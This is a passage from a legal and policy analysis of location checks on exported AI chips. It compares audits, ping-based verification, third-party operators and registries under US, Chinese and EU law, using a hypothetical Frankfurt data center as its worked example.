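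Nothing here is clearly illegal in China if the Shanghai company knew about and agreed to the location checks. The table shows how that could change.

| What happens | Chinese law most likely to apply | Who may have broken it |
|---|---|---|
| The designer never disclosed the location feature | Cybersecurity Law, Article 24 | The designer |
| The buyer runs critical infrastructure and the record is important data | Cybersecurity Law, Article 39 | The buyer, if it skipped the security assessment |
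| BIS asks the buyer for its chip inventory | Data Security Law, Article 36 | The buyer, if it answers without approval |
| BIS gets the inventory through the designer's Shanghai subsidiary | Data Security Law, Article 36 | The subsidiary |
| The inventory names a technician | Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | Whoever in China gave it to BIS without approval |
| The designer stops servicing chips that miss a ping | Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, Article 12 | The designer, if a court finds the US rule discriminatory |

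The designer would be in the worst position if Beijing used Decree 835 to prohibit compliance with the license condition. It would then break Chinese law with every ping and US law whenever a ping was missed. The designer could ask China for an exemption or ask BIS to change the license. If both refused, it would have to choose which government to disobey. Even if it left the Chinese market, it would still have to decide what to do about the 1,000 chips already there.

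A subpoena could create a similar conflict. If BIS demanded records that the designer's subsidiary kept in Shanghai, Article 36 would forbid the subsidiary to hand them over without approval. The parent might still have to produce them under American law. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a French law against supplying evidence abroad did not stop an American court from ordering companies to produce it. Records that the designer created and kept in California would largely avoid this problem.

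A repair request could create the same conflict for the designer. If the designer knew that the Shanghai company had resold some of the servers without a license, US law would forbid it to service them, but the new owner could sue it in China for refusing.

If smugglers brought the server to Shenzhen, its owner has probably never made an agreement with the chip's designer, so a Chinese regulator could treat the ping as unauthorized access. But the owner may be reluctant to complain, because the server may also have evaded Chinese customs. Customs has stepped up its inspections of Nvidia chips, according to Zuhair's *China Escalates Crackdown on NVIDIA AI Chips*.

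### Beijing's objection and Washington's answer

Beijing can argue that a US statute would make a Chinese-owned server in Shanghai report to a company that answers to the US government. The owner cannot easily confirm that the server reports only its location, because the chip's designer writes the firmware and can change it in the next update. Members of Congress have openly discussed going beyond location reporting, as in Foster's plan for chips that will not run without a license.

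The United States has acted on the same fear. In January 2025 BIS itself issued a rule barring certain Chinese technology from connected cars, partly because China might use it to collect data or control vehicles remotely. If a Chinese law required thousands of Chinese servers in Virginia to report to Shenzhen every week, US officials would be unlikely to accept an assurance that the servers sent only a serial number.

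The American answer is that nobody has to buy an H200, that a seller may attach conditions to a dangerous product, and that a ping reveals much less than the list of cloud customers BIS already requires from applicants. Chinese law imposes similar conditions. Article 16 of China's Export Control Law requires foreign buyers of controlled goods to promise not to resell them or change their use without permission, and Article 17 provides for the authorities to verify end users. In October 2025 China also claimed control over some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths, but it suspended that rule a month later.

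This answers the complaint about sovereignty fairly well when a buyer has agreed to a check whose limits it can test, but a promise from Washington cannot resolve the worry about firmware. The United States also benefits less from checking these chips than from checking those in Malaysia, because BIS has already allowed a licensed H200 to be in China and mainly needs to know whether the military is using it. A ping from Seoul cannot show whether a chip is at an internet company in Shanghai or an army laboratory in Beijing.

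## How the design of a check changes its legal risk

Supporters of the Chip Security Act expect careful design to avoid most legal conflicts over location checks, and they are largely right about chips whose owners cooperate. A well-designed check can leave out personal data and business secrets and work without sending US officials into foreign buildings. But it cannot replace the consent of an owner who was never asked, or override a host country's ban on such checks.

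The Congressional Budget Office (2026) read the bill as potentially letting the Commerce Department choose among on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers. The office expected the cost to companies to stay below the threshold that budget law sets for large private-sector mandates. No regulator appears to have approved or rejected any of these designs for chips, so their legal risks have to be inferred from their features.

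| Design | Data collected | Holder | Consent needed | Laws mainly engaged | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic on-site audit | Serial numbers, rack positions, photographs, staff names | Auditor and owner; BIS if it gets the file | Owner's, for entry; host state's if US officials take part, and in a few countries for private auditors too | Privacy and trade secret law; host-state rules on official acts | The owner stages the site, or the host state treats the auditor as a US agent |
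| Pings run and stored by the chip designer | Chip identifier, time, length of round trip, network address | Designer | Owner's, and perhaps that of customers leasing whole servers; host state's only if local law requires it | US hacking law; EU rules on device access and machine data | The owner withdraws consent |
| Pings run by a certified third party | The same, with codes in place of owners' names | Third party; the designer can match codes to owners | The same, plus agreement to share data with the third party | The same, plus confidentiality contracts | Weak statutory secrecy for records that never reach BIS |
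| Registry held by BIS | Every chip's serial number, location and current user | BIS | Owner's cooperation; host state's if its law restricts disclosure or BIS contacts chips itself | ECRA's secrecy rule; EU limits on foreign demands; host-state secrecy laws | A foreign government objects to a US map of its computing sites |

### 10,000 chips in Frankfurt

Suppose a Singapore company owns a data center in Frankfurt with 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips. It leases half of them, as whole servers, to a carmaker and a bank, and rents out the rest by the hour to smaller customers.

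For some exports, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may have no license to which it could attach a location check. Its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires a license for chips going to Singapore but not for chips going to Germany. Because the requirement depends on the destination, a Singapore owner apparently doesn't need a license if the chips go straight to Frankfurt. The check would then be voluntary for the owner unless BIS changed its rules or Congress passed the Chip Security Act.

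An on-site audit could check a random sample of chips instead of every rack. If 500 of the 10,000 chips were missing, a sample of 60 would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only 100 were missing, the sample would need to be about 300 for the same chance. Photographing serial numbers but no faces would remove much of the privacy problem. German law gives a company's works council, which represents employees, a say over equipment that can monitor staff, so fixed inspection cameras might need its agreement. The bank would probably want notice before an outsider opened its servers. A private auditor could enter under a contract with the owner, but a BIS officer would also need Germany's consent.

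If the chip designer pinged all 10,000 chips weekly, it would create 520,000 records a year. The owner could agree to the pings for the shared machines, but for the leased servers the designer should also ask the carmaker and the bank, which may count as users. If the same contract terms covered every chip, including permission to report suspected diversion to BIS, the designer would not have to work out which servers the EU Data Act covers.

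A certified third party could run the same pings using codes, without being told who owned the chips. The codes would give the owner's business secrets only limited protection, because the third party still needs a network address to reach each chip, and public records often show which company holds an address. The third party would therefore have to delete the addresses quickly or receive the replies through a relay.

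The registry would require the most from the Singapore company. The July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act would have let Commerce record the "location and current end-user" of each chip. If a company that rents a server counts as its end user, the Singapore company would have to update the registry whenever it found a new tenant, and its contracts with the carmaker and the bank might forbid it from naming them. If BIS ordered the disclosure, the EU's conditions for foreign demands on cloud companies could also apply.

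A ping would not detect one serious violation at this site, renting out chips without a required license, because the chips would stay in Frankfurt. Under the November rule, the owner needs a license to rent more than about 760 of its H200s, or 8% of the data center, to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster explain that the requirement can apply even if the company holding the chips was not party to the original sale, and that linked data centers are counted together. Hoefer makes the same objection to location tracking in general, because a processor in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

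To find out who is renting the chips, an auditor would need to see how much capacity the owner provided to each customer. Avellar and Grunewald propose such audits and rate them as moderately effective and relatively invasive. These audits would expose customer names and usage records, which a location check does not, so they would break the promise that a check reveals only where the chips are.

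### A yes or no instead of coordinates

According to IAPS, knowing which country a chip is in may be enough for some purposes. The June 2026 amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require even less, since a mechanism would only have to show whether a chip had been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern".

A nearby landmark server could make that question easy to answer for the Frankfurt site. If the signal travels through fiber, a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 km away. That range includes Paris and Prague, but no part of China or Russia. To show that the chip was still in Germany, the server would need a reply within about 1 millisecond, which limits the distance to 100 km. The server could then record "outside destinations of concern" or "inside Germany" and discard the measurement.

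Reporting a chip's location less precisely would make the record much less useful to competitors, thieves and foreign intelligence services. It would also weaken the case for treating the results as important data under Vietnamese or Chinese law, although a list of a million chips in one country would still be sensitive. The EU's device-access rule would still apply, because it depends on whether the check reads information from the machine, not on how precisely the result locates it. The US hacking law would also still apply, because a less precise result doesn't make an unauthorized ping lawful.

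A check that gives only a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a chip is in China, also detects fewer violations. The July 2025 draft would have required a report if a chip was anywhere other than the location on its license application. Moving a server from Frankfurt to Paris could breach such a license, but the check would still show only that the chip was not in China. Commerce would need to decide which violations matter before choosing how little location data to record.

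### Retention, storage and reporting

The designer could delete a chip's network address immediately after checking the reply, and keep the round-trip time for a few months to spot sudden changes, which can mean that someone has moved the chip. Short retention must also comply with the EAR's five-year recordkeeping rule. BIS could make this possible by stating that routine passing results are not transaction records. Even then, a company could not delete results that BIS had already requested.

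Storing the results in the host state has limited legal benefit. A log in Frankfurt might satisfy a rule requiring a local copy, but opening it from California can still count as a transfer under EU privacy law if it contains personal data. Local storage would not keep an American company's log from US authorities, and in China it would subject the log to the ban on unapproved disclosure to foreign law enforcement. Giving control of the log to an independent German company would offer more protection than having an American company keep it on a rented German server, but it would also make it harder for BIS to get evidence.

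Supporters put much weight on reporting only credible evidence of diversion. This is one of the more effective choices legally, because European rules treat a specific, justified disclosure more favorably than a continuous feed of data. If 0.1% of pings failed for innocent reasons, the Frankfurt site would have about 520 false alarms a year. Reporting only chips that failed two weeks in a row would reduce that to about one false report every two years, if the failures were independent. But real failures would often come in groups, since one broken network link can disconnect hundreds of chips, so the designer should ask the owner for an explanation before reporting them.

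But the designer can set its own threshold only if US law allows it. The June amendment would also let Commerce require reports of failed checks, once the company has had time to investigate them. Commerce could preserve much of the benefit by counting a site visit as part of that investigation.

### What a sales contract can and cannot do

A contract is the simplest way to make pings lawful, because it can show that the owner knew about them and agreed. It should state what the ping collects, who receives the result, how long they keep it and what would lead to a report to BIS. It should also offer an audit as an alternative, so that the owner has a real choice. A vague clause letting the seller "monitor the product for compliance" would be easier to challenge, particularly in Europe.

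The contract's terms must also reach the company that runs the servers. If the designer sells to a server builder, which sells to a distributor, which sells to the Singapore company, each seller has to include the terms in its own contract. The Singapore company would then have to include them in its leases with the carmaker and the bank. As a safeguard, the designer could also ask the operator to accept the terms again when it first activates the location software.

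Resale can still leave the designer without the new owner's consent. If the Singapore company sold 1,000 chips to a Polish firm without mentioning the pings, the contract would give the designer a claim against the seller, but it would not prove that the Polish firm had agreed. The same could happen if the Singapore company went bankrupt and an administrator auctioned its servers. After learning of a sale, the designer could stop pinging the chips until the new owner accepted the terms, but smugglers hide their sales. For a stolen or smuggled chip, BIS would do better to rely on the US hacking law's exception for investigators and on help from the host state than on a contract the new owner never saw.

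A contract also cannot make a check legal where the host state forbids it. If Germany banned reports to BIS on certain sites, the Singapore company's signature would not protect its German staff from prosecution. The contract could, however, provide for an inspection by German officials instead, or let the parties suspend the check while the exporter asked BIS to change its requirement. Without such a clause, the exporter might have promised one government something that another prohibits.

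Many of these problems would be smaller if the owner started the check. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes location reporting as a way for owners to provide evidence that they have not diverted their chips. In the Frankfurt case, the owner would ask a landmark server for a message, have its chips sign the replies, and send the result to the exporter or BIS. Nobody outside the company would need to access its machines, and the Data Act leaves an owner largely free to share data about its own hardware. The signature and the timing would be as hard to fake as in any other ping. But the owner could still refuse, and host-state secrecy laws would still apply. O'Gara and colleagues also want rules on how third parties may obtain and act on the information, since an owner cannot control what happens to a result after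 handing it over.

### Nvidia's opt-in software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced monitoring software that data centers could choose to install. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) calls it Fleet Intelligence. A program that the operator installs on its servers reports the chips' power use, workload, memory traffic, errors and software settings to a dashboard that Nvidia hosts. Nvidia said the program could read this information but not change how the chips run.

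Nvidia's location feature is a form of ping-based verification that uses the company's own servers, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Nvidia reportedly planned to introduce it on its Blackwell chips, which include the B200.

Nvidia is in a stronger legal position when operators use the check voluntarily. The operator has authorized the access and may not need to give separate consent in Europe. The pings are also a supplier's private conduct. Tenants who lease whole servers may still need to agree, and Nvidia still needs a contract that covers its use of the data.

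The service also collects much more data than a location check requires, so a leak would do more damage than if the service held only a list of countries. A data center that wants only to prove where its chips are should be able to turn on the location feature without sending the other data.

The legal position would change if BIS required the software. BIS could instead accept it as one of several ways to comply, which would leave operators a choice. If installing it were the only way to buy controlled chips, a European regulator would have good reason to doubt that the customer had freely consented, even if Nvidia still called the software opt-in. A US court would probably also treat the pings as government action.

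Even if a location check is voluntary, BIS might be able to subpoena the results, and Nvidia might have to stop servicing a chip found in Shenzhen. An operator violating export controls therefore has a strong reason not to install the software, so a voluntary system would mostly confirm the location of chips whose owners comply.

### Who should run the checks

CSET recommends that regulators who adopt location verification begin with a flexible rule that lets each responsible company choose its own method while the industry tests the various methods. BIS could later require the methods that worked best or continue to let companies choose.

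A voluntary trial is sensible legally as well as technically. The Frankfurt operator could choose audits if its tenants objected to pings, and BIS would learn which countries' laws caused trouble before making a method compulsory. However, consent to a trial may not cover a later mandate. Companies should say in their contracts whether the pings may continue after the trial, and ask for consent again if the pings' purpose or recipient changes.

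CSET proposes making one body responsible for reporting chips that are not where they should be. That body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, would know every chip's intended location and check it, even after several resales. It would need up-to-date information on every sale. Recording a new owner's name would not by itself make it lawful to ping that owner's chip.

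CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip designer has a commercial reason not to discover that a large customer is diverting chips. Customers that compete with the designer would also trust a third party more with their logs.

But certification creates new problems. If BIS certifies a company, instructs it and can dismiss it, a foreign government might see that company as an arm of the US government. The company's routine records might also fall outside the secrecy rules that bind BIS. Congress could extend those rules to certified companies, and BIS could limit itself to setting standards and receiving reports, without choosing which chips to ping. For the Frankfurt site, a German company that both governments had approved would be safer still.

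Inspections raise a similar question about independence. IAPS has proposed that BIS accredit private export auditors and develops the idea in a separate report, *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. Avellar and Grunewald write that these auditors could trace sales documents, inspect data centers in person or by video, and review how exporters vet their customers. They argue that BIS needs the help because even the administration's $450 million budget request for fiscal year 2027 would not fully close the agency's resource gap.

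An accredited auditor could visit a data center in Frankfurt under the owner's contract, without an American official entering the building. But BIS should not let the owner choose any auditor it likes, because a dishonest company could pick a friendly one, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case. BIS could instead assign auditors at random from an approved list and remove those who missed obvious fraud. That would make the audits more reliable, but the more closely BIS directed them, the more they would resemble official US inspections.

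The auditors would also need to know which chips to look for. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a secure platform where BIS could share exporters' shipping declarations with the auditors. Those filings are confidential, so BIS would need the exporter's permission or a legal basis for releasing them. Sharing only the serial numbers and destination for the site under inspection would reduce the legal risk.

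### Sites that cannot answer a ping

Some data centers keep their machines "air-gapped", meaning cut off from outside networks. Military agencies, banks and AI companies may do this to protect sensitive data. Connecting the chips to a landmark server would end that isolation, so these sites need another kind of check.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says such sites could comply through audits or certificates. But under the July 2025 draft, a certificate had to come from a US-headquartered company or its subsidiary, and Commerce had to find that the company had "continuous and sufficiently secure control and operation" of the chips. If the Singapore company disconnected its Frankfurt data center and ran the site itself, it could not use a certificate and would probably have to accept audits.

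Besides reading the stickers, an auditor could confirm a chip's identity by having it produce a cryptographic signature while switched on, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest. At an air-gapped site, the auditor could give staff a random number to enter on the internal network, then check the signed answer against the designer's records, a test that a dummy server would fail. The auditor would need to be physically present, because without a timed reply from a known place, the signature would identify the chip but not its location.

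Another option is to have the owner send a few randomly chosen chips to a US consulate. Avellar and Grunewald think this would be a small burden, citing a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing center that replaced about 0.45% of them each year. At the same rate, the Frankfurt data center would already be replacing about 45 of its 10,000 chips a year. But a site handling classified work may not be allowed to release its hardware.

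For such a site, the host government could send its own inspectors and give BIS a signed count without serial numbers, floor plans or staff names. BIS would have to trust that government, but this arrangement would avoid most of the conflicts over privacy, secrecy and sovereignty. The two governments would also need to agree on who may claim to be air-gapped, since a smuggler could falsely claim that status to explain why 1,000 chips had never responded to a ping. A complete register of genuine air-gapped sites would solve that problem, but it would also list many of the places that governments most want to hide. Each host government might therefore prefer to keep its own list and confirm sites to BIS one at a time.
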